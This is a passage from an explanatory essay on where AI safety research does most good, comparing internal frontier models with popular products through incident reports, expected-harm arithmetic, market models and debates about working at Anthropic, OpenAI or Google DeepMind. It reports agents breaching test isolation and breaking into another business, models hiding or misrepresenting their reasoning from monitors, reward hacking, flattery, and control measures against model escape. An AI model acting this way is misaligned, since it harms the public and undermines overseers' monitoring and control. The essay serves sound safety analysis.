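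The number of users can still matter because it affects H. If a hundred million people each leave an agent running all day, those agents will work far more unsupervised hours than any laboratory's staff could arrange. A popular agent product could therefore cause both kinds of harm, although each agent would normally have narrower permissions than one inside the developer's own network.

### Whether small damage so far is reassuring

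None of these incidents is known to have injured anyone. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said he believed OpenAI had no malicious intent. Some of the tests were set up badly, and ITPro traces misconfigurations behind incidents at Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to one testing firm, Irregular. A sceptic can reasonably conclude that developers should configure their tests properly and extend their existing safeguards to internal models. That would be a limited engineering job and no reason to take researchers away from products that a billion people use. Judging by 2026 alone, bad replies to vulnerable people may well have done more harm than escaped agents.

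Misconfiguration is only part of the explanation. OpenAI had tested the isolation that failed in July and believed it worked. The September incident happened after the company spent two months tightening its controls. OpenAI also says that the cheating it observes has become more complex as its models have become more capable, and that other companies' models, including open-source ones, will soon have comparable abilities.

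The best remedy, monitoring, may also become less effective over time. It depends on being able to read a model's reasoning, and Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that some unreleased models hide their reasoning or produce misleading versions of it. Her sources are anonymous, but according to InfoCom, OpenAI has said publicly that monitoring gets harder as models become more capable. An investigator of the July breach, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the breach "a major warning shot" and thought it might be the last.

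A large number of harmless incidents is only weak evidence that catastrophes are rare. Suppose all 80 incidents in California's lawsuit were real, independent and far short of catastrophe. If 3.7% of such incidents (about one in 27) ended in catastrophe, there would be about a 5% chance of seeing none in 80. The record is therefore compatible with a true rate of zero or one as high as 3.7%. Next year's incidents will also involve more capable models, so even a much longer record would be an uncertain guide to them.

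### An accident compared with 24,000 conversations

Suppose a year of safety work on internal models would cut the yearly chance of an accident that harms 10 million people by 0.1 percentage points, for example from 0.5% to 0.4%. In expectation, this spares 10,000 people a year:

10,000,000 × 0.001 = 10,000

The alternative is the update to ChatGPT's replies to suicidal users, which improves 24,000 conversations a week, or about 1.25 million a year. If one poor reply in 1,000 does serious harm, the update spares about 1,250 people a year, and the work on internal models does eight times as much good. At one in 100, the update spares about 12,500 people a year and does more good than the work on internal models. The two do equal good at one in 125, if we count each harmed person the same in both cases.

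| Poor replies that do serious harm | People the update spares in a year | Cut in the accident's yearly chance that spares as many |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | about 12 | 1 in 800,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 1,250 | 1 in 8,000 |
| 1 in 125 | about 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 1 in 100 | about 12,500 | 1 in 800 |

OpenAI has published nothing that rules out any row of the table. The effect of work on the accident is even harder to estimate, because nobody knows the starting chance of the accident or how much of it a year of work would remove. If the yearly chance is one in 10,000, even removing the danger completely would spare only 1,000 people in expectation.

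A randomised trial could narrow the range of estimates for the conversations, but no developer can run one for a rare accident, because it would take thousands of years of observation with and without the extra safety work. A developer can measure how often agents break rules in a test and how quickly staff notice. But there are many steps between an agent getting onto the internet and an accident that harms 10 million people, and no one has observed the later ones.

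In the International AI Safety Report, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe an "evidence dilemma" for policymakers. AI systems improve quickly while evidence about their risks arrives slowly, so acting early may entrench measures that don't work, and waiting may leave society exposed. Pre-release testing has also become less reliable, because models more often distinguish a test from real use. A researcher choosing whether to study an internal model or a popular product must likewise decide with limited evidence about the risks of each.

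The size of the imagined accident matters as much as its probability. If an accident would kill all eight billion people alive, lowering its probability by one in 800,000 would save 10,000 lives in expectation, but no method could distinguish a reduction that small from none at all. People who agree on all the facts about the 2026 incidents can therefore still disagree about priorities. Those willing to multiply tiny probabilities by enormous losses will prioritize the internal models on almost any guess at the reduction, while those who won't act on probabilities that nobody can check may prioritize the conversations.

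### Safety work moves towards training and internal use

OpenAI's rules used to focus on release. Under the 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*, the company would not deploy a model with "High" capability in a dangerous field until it had sufficiently reduced the associated risks. The framework required safeguards against those risks during development only at the next level, "Critical".

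The July breach led OpenAI to add requirements at earlier stages. It now requires chain-of-thought monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools during reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward) or evaluation. According to eWeek, monitoring adds 20% to the computing needed during development. On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that a developer should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of this kind. The company's long-term aim is a safety case, a full evidence-based argument like those used in the aviation and nuclear industries, but it admits that AI developers can't yet meet that standard.

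OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, sets out different protections for three stages. The company isolates models during research, tests their alignment and watches their behaviour closely during internal deployment, and adds protection against misuse and misalignment on a large scale for outside customers. It no longer connects frontier training environments to the live internet, and it accepts that its new demands for evidence will slow releases, as IT之家 reports. These policy statements don't show how many people or how much computing each stage receives, so the size of the shift is unclear.

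Two days earlier, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* had named four outside organisations whose staff would examine its systems from within. In a passage quoted by the blogger Zvi, OpenAI said the initial assessments would focus on models "during training and internal use".

- **Apollo Research** will place six people at OpenAI for four months. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that they will look for attempts by models to subvert the controls on themselves or their successors, including during internal use.
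- **METR** will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run.
- **Transluce** will spend six weeks on the company's own alignment tests. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that it wants to know how well they capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking.
- **Goodfire** will study the inner workings of models during training, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's researchers.

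Critics compared these terms with OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman's promise in September to give outside evaluators "employee-like access". Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety group Nightingale, who noted that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack and that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that in many cases OpenAI can choose which staff the assessors speak to. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen the arrangements.

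The restrictions matter more for an internal model than for a public one. Anyone can test ChatGPT and publish the results, as several groups have done with its mental-health replies, but outsiders can learn only what the developer shows them about an unreleased model. Zvi notes that Transluce won't be able to publish any results about internal-only models. Even so, the assessors will see evidence about training that no outside test of ChatGPT could provide.

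### Keeping models in-house

On 24 November, Mills reported for Axios that Anthropic and OpenAI both had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees no longer believed the companies could release them safely. She spoke to more than two dozen people with knowledge of the debate. Some wanted to keep future frontier models for internal use, and others wanted to stop training new ones. Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* describes a compromise in which outsiders would get the models' abilities only through narrower products for business, science and mathematics.

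Neither company has adopted any of these as a general policy. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol for professional use a week before the report, according to Exame. Anthropic had delayed pre-training (the first stage of training, on huge amounts of data) for new models by six weeks. It told Axios the delay allowed for more security, but said it had made the decision independently of any security incidents, according to InfoCom.

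Anthropic's spokesperson also told Axios, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." The four factors in the formula support this. Withholding a model prevents the public from misusing it, which matters if it could help them attack computer networks. But the model remains just as capable, and staff may still give it wide permissions and let it work for long hours. An internal model that engineers use every day differs greatly from the hypothetical boxed theorem-prover described on Arbital. It may also affect the public indirectly, since developers can use it to write code for their products or to help build the next model.

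Keeping the strongest models in-house would also leave fewer people able to notice problems. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* reported that Representative Greg Casar of Texas said the public deserved to hear directly from the employees raising the alarm. OpenAI has since proposed common standards that would require developers to prove their safeguards were adequate each time their models were about to pass a set level of capability. According to InfoCom, the proposal doesn't specify how the limits would be enforced or what role governments would play. OpenAI's suggested measure is based partly on how well a model predicts text, and outsiders can't verify the scores the company has published for its own models.

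## Where one more researcher changes most

The system with the largest total risk may not be the one where another researcher would prevent the most harm. The July breach revealed the danger of internal models, but it also led OpenAI to move staff to security and alignment, which lowers the value of adding one more person to work on those models.

### Diminishing returns

Teams usually fix the worst and easiest faults first, so each added researcher tends to prevent less harm than the one before. Suppose that harm falls with the square root of the number of researchers:

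Harm remaining = H / √n

H is the number of people harmed in a year when one researcher works on the system, and n is the number of researchers. The figures below are invented.

| | Popular assistant | Companion app |
|---|---|---|
| People harmed with one researcher (H) | 100,000 | 2,000 |
| Researchers now (n) | 400 | 4 |
| People harmed now | 5,000 | 1,000 |
| People harmed with one more researcher | 4,994 | 894 |
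| Harm the next researcher prevents | 6 | 106 |

The popular assistant still harms five times as many people as the app, but the next researcher would do about 17 times as much good at the app. The assistant would be the better choice only if about 60 or fewer researchers already worked on it.

The total of 400 researchers can be misleading, because the effect of adding one depends on how many already work on the same fault. Suppose flattery accounts for 3,000 of the 5,000 people the assistant harms, and only four of the 400 researchers work on it. By the same rule, a fifth researcher on flattery would spare about 317 people, three times as many as she would at the app.

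### Harms a company will fix anyway

A company has its own reasons to fix some faults. If an assistant gives hospital staff the wrong drug doses, the hospital may cancel its contract. Courts and regulators can make other faults expensive. The pressure to fix a fault is much weaker when users like it, or when the victims can't trace the harm to the product.

The pressure also changes over time. In June 2026, a researcher who got OpenAI to monitor its security tests might have prevented the attack on Hugging Face. By November OpenAI required that monitoring, so the same work would have been redundant.

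*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models how much companies would invest in safety for profit alone. It considers one provider of a language model and several competing firms that build it into their services, such as travel agencies with customer-service chatbots. When a chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency loses money or reputation, but the provider bears none of that loss directly.

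The players act in this order:

1. The provider decides how much to spend on making its model safer.
2. Each firm bargains with the provider over the fee for using the model.
3. Each firm decides how much further safety training to do for its own use.
4. The firms decide how much to produce, and the market sets their prices.

Each firm's cost for every unit it sells is:

Cost = a + b / (F + P^ρ)^β

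F is the amount of safety data the firm collects, and P is the amount the provider collects. The exponent ρ lies between 0 and 1, because the provider's general data suits a travel agency less well than the agency's own. The exponent β sets how fast accidents fall as data accumulates. b is the accident cost that more data can remove, and a is the cost that would remain with a perfectly trained model.

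The provider invests in safety because a safer model is worth more to the firms, and it receives part of that gain through its fees. Suppose that some extra safety training would save each of 20 agencies $10,000, and that the provider can bargain for 40% of any gain. It would collect an extra $80,000 in flat subscription fees, so it will do the training if the training costs less than that. If the training costs $120,000, the provider won't do it, although it would save the agencies $200,000 in total. The agencies would be better off paying for it jointly, but each bargains alone. This is why Tsoy finds that a provider may invest too little, even judged only by the industry's profits.

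### What the model implies for an extra researcher

In Tsoy's model, a firm cuts its own safety work when the provider does more. Say each agency wants 100 units of safety data in total and the provider's data is worth 40, so each agency adds 60. If a charity then pays for extra work at the provider worth 10 units, each agency adds only 50, and its customers are as safe as before. The gift makes them safer only if it takes the provider's contribution above 100, and even then the provider might cut its own spending in response.

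The equations also imply that, for harms companies pay for, firms' own safety work removes the advantage of working on the more popular product. Each firm adds safety data until the next unit saves it no more than the unit costs. A unit costs the same in a large market as in a small one, so wherever firms do some safety work, the next unit saves them the same amount of money. If β is 1, firms in a market 100 times as large collect ten times as much safety data and have ten times the total accident costs, but one more unit of data is worth no more there. The advantage remains for harms to users or strangers that the company doesn't pay for.

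Competition among the firms pushes their investment in safety in opposite directions. A firm with fewer accidents has lower costs and takes sales from its rivals, so each firm invests more than would maximise the industry's joint profit. But competition also shrinks every firm's profits, and with them the gain from avoiding accidents. As the number of firms grows, total safety work per product can fall at first, then rise again because a provider with many customers earns more from each improvement. With enough customers, the provider may do so much safety work that the firms do none themselves.

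Lawsuits would not necessarily change this. If a court moves part of the existing liability from the travel agency to the provider, the provider charges a higher fee and safety stays the same. New liability raises safety investment if training can remove most of the accidents, but otherwise it makes the whole business less profitable and may reduce investment.

Tsoy's theoretical model uses no data from real companies, and Tsoy assumes that the firms are alike and that more safety data never makes an AI model less useful. The theoretical model also describes business customers, whereas someone who asks ChatGPT for advice at home doesn't negotiate a fee that reflects the harm it might do her.

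Tsoy explicitly leaves out catastrophic risks and considers only smaller errors that become steadily rarer with more data. His reasoning would be hard to extend to catastrophes. A company can't lose more than it owns, so a harm ten times larger than its total assets gives it no more reason for caution than one just large enough to bankrupt it. The case for adding researchers whom the market wouldn't pay for is therefore stronger for catastrophic harms than for smaller errors such as bad travel advice.

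### Sum, weakest link and best effort

The value of an extra researcher also depends on how the safety of different companies combines. In a 1983 paper on public goods, the economist Jack Hirshleifer compared three rules: total protection can equal the sum of everyone's contributions, the smallest contribution, or the largest. To illustrate the second, he imagined a round island where each citizen builds the sea wall along their own land, and the sea comes in over the lowest stretch.

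Suppose three AI companies have safety levels of 9, 6 and 2.

| Rule | Overall safety | Where one more unit helps | Closest case in AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 17 | At any of the three | Everyday harms |
| Weakest link | 2 | Only at the company with 2 | Loss of control |
| Best single effort | 9 | Only at the company with 9 | An alignment method that everyone could copy |

The total everyday harm from AI systems is the sum of the harms to each company's users. If Claude gives its users better medical advice, they benefit regardless of what ChatGPT tells its own users. The total has to weight each company by its number of users, so reach matters most for these harms, subject to the diminishing returns above.

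Loss of control is closer to a weakest-link problem, because one escaped system could be enough for a catastrophe however careful the other developers are. Suppose two careful companies each have a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year, and a careless company has a 10% chance. If the three are independent, the chance that at least one causes a catastrophe is 11.8%. Halving the risk at the careless company lowers this to 6.9%, while halving it at one of the careful companies lowers it only to 11.3%. A researcher concerned with loss of control should therefore go to the careless company, if she can achieve anything there. She should also consider how capable its models are, since a careless company with weak models may be unable to cause a catastrophe at all, but she can ignore how many people use its products.

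The rule of the best single effort applies to an alignment method that everyone could copy. Once one team has a method that works, a second team's inferior method adds nothing. This favours gathering the strongest researchers wherever they are most productive, even on a model that nobody uses. But no one knows which team will succeed, so backing only one would be unwise. If each of ten independent teams had a 10% chance, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 65%. The rule also assumes that the method works on other companies' systems and that those companies adopt it.

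### Anthropic or Google DeepMind

In *AI safety researchers might be allocated too heavily to Anthropic* (2024), the alignment researcher Mark Xu argued that more safety researchers should consider working at Google DeepMind. He thought Google might build the most capable models because it had a lot of talent and owned its computers, whereas Anthropic rented computers that their owner might one day want for a competing project. Xu also thought Anthropic's stronger safety culture made it a more pleasant place for safety researchers to work, so it would attract too many of them.

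Later results support his point about Google, since Gemini 4 Carbon led Artificial Analysis's capability index in autumn 2026. His claim about how people choose jobs has weaker support. He had heard that many researchers joined Anthropic without considering Google DeepMind, but said he had no first-hand evidence.

Respondents disagreed mainly about how a safety researcher does good. If she does it through her own research, Anthropic may be the better place even though it already has many safety researchers. One respondent suggested that strong researchers become more productive when they work together, because they learn from one another and give better feedback. The same respondent guessed that Anthropic also gave each safety researcher more computing power. If the gains from working together are large enough to outweigh diminishing returns, the hundredth researcher at one company could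 achieve more than the tenth at another.

If she does good by influencing the company, it helps Xu's case that Google DeepMind would have fewer people pressing for safety, but the same reply pointed out that the company is also harder to influence because it is larger and more bureaucratic. Another critic, who had spent tens of hours trying to understand and influence both companies, thought Google DeepMind couldn't be fixed. He thought Anthropic's safety culture was also inadequate, but that it might become the one good company of its kind. Others thought people overlooked Google DeepMind's strengths, such as its work on international coordination. Some of the agreement with Xu came from Google DeepMind staff who were recruiting in the same thread.

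The case for moving is strongest for someone who is good at persuading a large organisation and whose research doesn't depend on particular colleagues. Xu thought the choice between these two companies mattered less than whether to join a frontier developer at all.

### Parts that must all work, or layers that overlap

One reply to Xu said the answer depends on whether safety at a company is an "O-ring" process or a "Swiss cheese" one. In an O-ring process, named after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986, every part has to work. In a Swiss cheese process, each safeguard is a slice with holes, and an accident happens only when the holes line up.

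Suppose safety at a company depends on five parts that must all work. If four of them each work 95% of the time, raising the reliability of the fifth from 50% to 90% raises the chance that everything works from 41% to 73%. If the other four each work only half the time, the same improvement raises it from 3% to 6%. A researcher who accepts this O-ring model should therefore join a company that already does most things well. The reply also concluded that she might be less keen to join any frontier developer, presumably because one person can't repair every part.

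When safeguards overlap, a researcher who adds a new one prevents more accidents at the company whose existing safeguards are weaker. A safeguard that catches half of all accidents prevents ten a year at a company that has 20, but only one at a company that has two.

The July breach looks more like a case of missing layers of defense, since the monitoring that OpenAI wasn't running on those tests might have been enough to stop it. But a company's leadership may still be a single point of failure, because a researcher who adds another alarm achieves nothing if executives ignore them all.

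### If someone else would have taken the job

*Reasons for and against working on technical AI safety*, an essay by a researcher about to join a safety team at a frontier company, says that far more people want such jobs than these companies can hire. It is unclear how much worse the next-best candidate would be.

Suppose the first candidate would do 100 units of good in the job and the runner-up 90. If the first candidate accepts, she adds the 10-unit difference between them, plus whatever good the runner-up then does elsewhere, say 40 units. So she should decline only if she would do more than 50 units of good elsewhere. This calculation leaves out the charge in *What just happened?* that alignment researchers helped the leading companies build more capable models.

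A commenter on the essay thought the researcher should usually accept the company's job offer, because outside funding is scarce. If she declines, the company will hire someone who cares less about safety, and she may get no grant or take one that another safety researcher would have had. The essay is more favourable to outside work, on the grounds that most promising research programmes began outside the frontier companies. Its example is AI control, which Redwood Research pioneered. AI control tries to keep AI systems from causing harm even if they are working against their developers.

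Good counts of safety staff would help here, but the participants argue mostly from impressions. Any count also depends on who qualifies. If a company included people who filter requests about weapons, people who protect children, and people who study whether models scheme against their developers, readers could learn little from the total about how crowded any one of those fields is. Counts also go out of date quickly when people leave. *Have we already lost?* claims that OpenAI's Preparedness team, which deals with the company's most severe risks, has had a fair number of departures. A researcher deciding where to work would do better to ask a team what it would do without her than to compare headcounts.

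### Ten people at a careless company

If the weakest link matters most, even a very small safety team could be valuable where there would otherwise be none. In *Ten people on the inside*, Shlegeris (2025) imagines a company whose leaders talk about AI risk but don't take seriously the danger that their own models might work against them, while ten of its employees do. Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, thinks these ten could substantially reduce the risk by gathering evidence of danger, installing safeguards against a model's escape, and working on making a model trustworthy enough to take over some decisions.

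A safety team inside a careless company would have little power, so its measures would have to use few resources. Shlegeris sometimes imagines such a team with 3% of the company's computing power. The measures also couldn't interfere with other people's work, because the company would remove any that did. Shlegeris recommends that safety researchers elsewhere develop methods the team could use. If the careless company is clearly in the lead, he thinks more responsible companies behind it should perhaps prioritize developing these methods over reducing the risks of their own systems.

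In the discussion that followed, he said he usually advised people against leaving a company with very few safety staff. He made an exception for Anthropic because many people there would try to put reasonable safeguards in place anyway, so one more would add much less. Xu reached a similar conclusion about crowding.

Critics thought he overestimated what the ten could do. Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, said that almost anything useful would disrupt everyone else's work, because production systems are complicated. He allowed that the team might monitor internal use after the fact without much disruption. He guessed that ten people would get about 0.3% of the computing power, which he thought was still enough for useful work. Another critic doubted that a rushed company would give 3% to a subject it didn't care about. Defenders of the idea accepted that at least some of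 the ten would need unusual political skill.

Other commenters on *Ten people on the inside* warned that a company might hide its riskiest project from the ten, or stop hiring people like them. One asked whether the ten would do more good through the undemanding measures their company would tolerate than by working at another company. The answer depends on the person, but the comparison is the right one, because a researcher whose proposals all get blocked could have spent that year elsewhere.

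OpenAI's experience in 2026 supports the critics on two points, even though it had far more than ten people working on safety. Before the July breach, in which OpenAI's agents broke into another business, early warnings about the agents' messages did not spread within the company. Only after the breach did OpenAI accept monitoring that required 20% extra computing, far more than a team with a 3% budget could have provided.

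### Shlegeris's later view

In Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model*, Shlegeris says he is now "less into this theory of change" and more interested in getting companies to accept larger sacrifices for safety. He still thinks that a few people using methods that require little sacrifice are reasonably likely to be an important source of risk reduction.

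His newer essay explains when it is worth developing safety methods that sacrifice less usefulness. Suppose a company will give up a fixed amount of usefulness for safety and lets its safety staff choose how. They will pick whatever adds the most safety for the least loss, so a method that provides the same safety with less loss makes the company safer. A company could end up in this position if valuable employees threaten to quit unless it makes concessions.

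A company under pressure from the public, regulators or poorly informed employees will instead choose whatever satisfies those people at the lowest cost, which may do little for safety. A researcher who invents a better method can't assume that such a company will adopt it. She also has to ask whether outsiders can understand the demand to use it and check that the company has met that demand. Shlegeris thinks this situation may be the more important of the two.

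*The current bottleneck is political will* reports his colleague Ryan Greenblatt's tentative estimates of how much political will matters. If the world carries on roughly as it is, with perhaps ten people in each company trying to implement safety measures, Greenblatt puts the risk of an AI takeover at about 45%. Under a strong international agreement that slows development and is actually enforced, he puts it at about 7%.

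These are one person's guesses about whole worlds, so they don't measure what one researcher can do, but they allow a rough comparison. Someone who raised the chance of such an agreement by one in 1,000 would lower the risk by 0.038 percentage points. A researcher inside a company would do as much good by cutting the risk in today's world from 45% to 44.96%. Nobody can measure either effect, so the choice between the two kinds of work will depend largely on what the researcher is good at.

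## Whether a safety result carries over to other systems

Shlegeris advised researchers outside a careless company to develop methods that its few safety staff could use. That helps only if the methods work on the company's models and the staff can get them adopted. The third premise of the argument for following reach is that this rarely happens by itself, and that somebody therefore has to do the work on the popular product. If the premise is false, a researcher can study whatever system is easiest and still protect a billion users.

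### Training on human preferences

The most successful example of transfer began with Atari games and simulated robots. In 2017, Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind published a way to train a system towards a goal that nobody could write as a formula. A person watched pairs of short video clips and picked the better clip from each. A separate model learned to predict these choices, and the system learned to maximise the score that this model assigned. A simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of a person's time.

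OpenAI researchers tried the method on the language model GPT-2 in 2019 and on summaries of Reddit posts in 2020. In January 2022, the company made InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained this way, the default for its API customers. Anthropic published work on its own preference-trained assistant that April, and DeepMind did the same in September. OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November, and Meta released Llama 2-Chat in July 2023. The method took four and a half years to go from Atari games to a commercial product, and another year and a half to spread across the industry.

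Reinforcement learning from human feedback took little extra computing to adopt. Training the largest InstructGPT model took less than 2% of the computing that OpenAI had used to train GPT-3. The method also made the product better. Raters preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion, so even a company with no interest in safety had a reason to copy it. The method also spread when researchers changed companies. Dario Amodei and Tom Brown, who co-wrote the 2017 paper on it, later helped found Anthropic.

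Collecting the preferences was still expensive. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner) reports that Llama 2-Chat needed over 1.4 million human comparisons. Direct preference optimization, a simpler variant from 2023, dropped the separate reward model and trained directly on the preference pairs, which made the method practical for small teams.

Companies that copy a method can also copy its side effects, as happened with flattery. In 2023, Anthropic researchers found it in five assistants from three companies, and found that human raters sometimes preferred a flattering answer to a correct one.

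The method's inventors needed no users, which counts against the premise. In its favor, OpenAI took most of the prompts for training InstructGPT from its API customers, and its own staff spent years adapting the method to language.

### Training against written principles

Anthropic's *Constitutional AI*, published in December 2022, replaced human judgments about harm with a model's. In the first stage, the model answers a harmful request, criticises its answer against a written principle, rewrites it and trains on the rewritten version. In the second, a model compares pairs of answers against the principles, and its choices replace those of human raters.

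Anthropic released Claude, which was trained this way, in March 2023. That December, Google reported that part of Gemini's training was loosely inspired by the method, with Google's content policies as the principles. A year later, OpenAI described deliberative alignment, which teaches a model the text of its safety rules and trains it to reason about them before answering. OpenAI's method is similar to Anthropic's but not the same, so it is weaker evidence that the method transfers.

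A company that already trained on preferences only had to change the source of the comparisons, and it could then revise a rule by editing a sentence instead of briefing thousands of raters again. But companies adopted only the procedure and each wrote its own principles, so when Anthropic improves the wording of its constitution, ChatGPT's users don't benefit unless OpenAI writes something similar.

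### A method that failed on a larger model

These two histories overstate how often transfer happens, because people remember the methods that spread. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes a method that did not spread. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 searched for better ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model as its teacher. The weaker model stands in for humans who will have to supervise systems more capable than themselves. A method scores 0 if the strong model ends up no better than its teacher and 1 if the strong model reaches its full potential performance.

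Two human researchers spent seven days on a pair of small open-weight models and scored 0.23. The nine agents scored 0.97 after five more days, at a cost of about $18,000. Their best method also worked on kinds of task they had not practised on, scoring 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding. Their second-best method scored 0.75 on mathematics but worsened performance on coding.

Anthropic then tried the best method on Claude Sonnet 4, using its production training system, and found no statistically significant improvement. It cautions that it tested only one idea, with a simple scoring method, but it also observed that the agents tend to exploit opportunities specific to the models and data they are given. The method failed to carry over even though Anthropic owned both the method and the product and didn't have to persuade another company to adopt it.

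### Fixes that held on larger models

In August 2026, Chen and colleagues, working in Anthropic's fellowship programme, published a broader test. Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to fix ten faults, including flattery, deception and reward hacking, in open-weight models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. Each attempt had about half an hour of training on one processor. For each benchmark, the score was the share of the possible improvement that the agents achieved:

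Share of gap closed = (new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

A model that rises from 0.40 to 0.85 has closed 75% of its gap to 1.0. For each fault, the agents had to improve scores on three to five benchmarks, and the researchers combined the results using the geometric mean, which multiplies them together and takes the root. A method that closed 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third would score zero, while an ordinary average would give it 53%.

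According to Anthropic's summary, the best methods closed 26% to 96% of the gap, depending on the fault. For all ten faults, the leading method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The researchers then applied selected methods to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large, and the gains held.

This is good evidence that a fix can still work after a moderate change of size. It is weaker evidence about ChatGPT, because a model 4.7 times as large as one with 7 billion parameters has only about 33 billion. Developers don't publish the sizes of frontier models, but they are presumably much larger. The headline result also leaves out that scores for following instructions fell for all ten faults, and by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. The study's capability check missed these drops because it had so few test questions that it could only detect drops of more than about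 11 to 13 points. A company with a billion users would want a much finer check before it adopted any of these methods.

Chen and colleagues also found that methods developed against only one benchmark did not generalise. That may partly explain the failure in April, since the agents had developed their best method on a single set of chat tasks. If so, a researcher working on a small system can make her method more likely to transfer by testing it on varied problems from the start.

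In a separate trial, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8, from before most of its alignment training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet found a set of about 2,400 training examples that closed 65% of the gap on an automated audit. The released Opus 4.8, after Anthropic's full training, closed 72%. But Sonnet searched for its fix on Opus itself, using the same audit that produced the score. The trial suggests that fixing a frontier model can take little time and data, but it did not test whether a fix found on a small model would have worked on Opus.

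The title of the team's preprint, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), is more modest and fits the evidence better. All ten faults already had public benchmarks, and the team did not test whether the fixes survive long reinforcement learning on other tasks, a usual step in training a commercial model.

### What transfer depends on

Other companies can't use a method they don't know about. Preference training and *Constitutional AI* were both published, but a company can keep a safety result to itself, and its contracts may stop departing staff from taking it elsewhere.

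To spread, a method must also be cheap to adopt, and adopters need a reason to use it. Preference training cost little and improved sales. A safeguard that costs more can fail to spread even within the company that already has it. Monitoring agents' reasoning is more expensive than preference training, and OpenAI required it across its tests only after the July breach.

Some safety methods depend more than others on the two systems having similar architectures. Preference training needs only behaviour that people can compare, so it could move from robots to text. A monitor that reads a model's written reasoning, however, is useless on a model that reasons without writing anything readable.

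Applying outside safety work can take more than following a manual. In the July breach, OpenAI needed somebody to notice where an existing safeguard was missing. Some people doubt that a company needs its own safety researchers to apply outside work, because ordinary engineers could follow a sufficiently clear manual. That is plausible for a finished method like direct preference optimization.

A rough formula compares a year of work on a small system with a year on the popular product itself:

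Relative value = m × a × w

Here m is the number of useful fixes the researcher finds in a year on the small system, divided by the number she would find in a year on the popular product. The chance that the product's developer adopts a given fix is a, and the chance that an adopted fix works on the product is w. Suppose cheap experiments let her find five times as many fixes on the small system. If a and w are both 50%, her year there is worth 1.25 years on the product. If a is only 20% and w is still 50%, her year is worth half a year on the product.

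These numbers are invented, but they show the difference between doing safety research and getting its results adopted, which the premise treats as one task. In the second case, an engineer inside the company who raised the chance of adoption from 20% to 50% would add 0.75 of a year's value without discovering anything. Somebody does have to work on the popular product, as the premise says, but that doesn't mean the research has to happen there.

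### What takes real users to learn

Some faults are too rare for testers to find by chance. If a fault appears in one conversation in a million, testers who run 10,000 conversations have a 1% chance of seeing it, and they would need about 3 million for a 95% chance. In a product with 100 million conversations a day, the fault appears about 100 times a day, although somebody still has to recognise it.

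Real misuse is also hard to predict in testing. In August 2025, Anthropic reported that a criminal had used its coding agent to steal data from at least 17 organisations and extort them. Testers can imagine such a scheme, but can't tell which schemes will attract criminals or how the criminals will adapt once the company blocks them.

Short tests cannot reproduce some effects of long use. Sharma and colleagues could study the false beliefs that Claude had encouraged only because many people had been confiding in it.

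Wide release sometimes confirms a fault that testers had already partly noticed. In April 2025, OpenAI released a ChatGPT update that flattered people so heavily that the company began withdrawing it three days later. Formal tests and small live trials had looked good, but the release process included no test for flattery, and some expert testers had said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI could have confirmed the fault before release if it had followed up on their doubts.

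Developers can also learn about real operation from sources other than public use. After its models reached other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests, Anthropic admitted that its pre-release audits had not revealed misalignment this severe. It has since added a test that reproduces the situation, a badly configured hacking exercise with no permitted solution.

### Gradual release and the straight shot

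OpenAI has long treated release as a way to learn. In 2019 it published GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months, smallest first. In 2023 its chief executive, Sam Altman, argued that releasing a series of increasingly capable systems gives society time to adapt and lets the company correct mistakes before the stakes become very high.

Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, co-founded Safe Superintelligence (SSI) in June 2024 with the opposite plan. The company would sell nothing until it had built a safe superintelligence, meaning a system far more capable than people at almost everything. It had no other goal or product, and it published no research in its first two years, according to 机器之心's *Ilya新模型要来了？* (2026).

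Sutskever defends the plan by arguing that companies in the market have to join a "rat race" and make difficult trade-offs. In November 2025 he also told the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel that rivals spend much of their money running models for customers and much of their research effort on product features. Patel replied that, by public estimates, OpenAI was spending $5–6 billion a year on experiments alone, while SSI had raised $3 billion in total.

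When Patel asked whether SSI still planned to go straight to superintelligence, Sutskever said, "Maybe." He said the plan might change because superintelligence might take a long time to build and because there is value in having the most powerful AI out in the world where people can see it. He thinks even most AI researchers can't imagine much more powerful systems until they see one. Over the previous year, he had come to put more weight on releasing AI incrementally and in advance.

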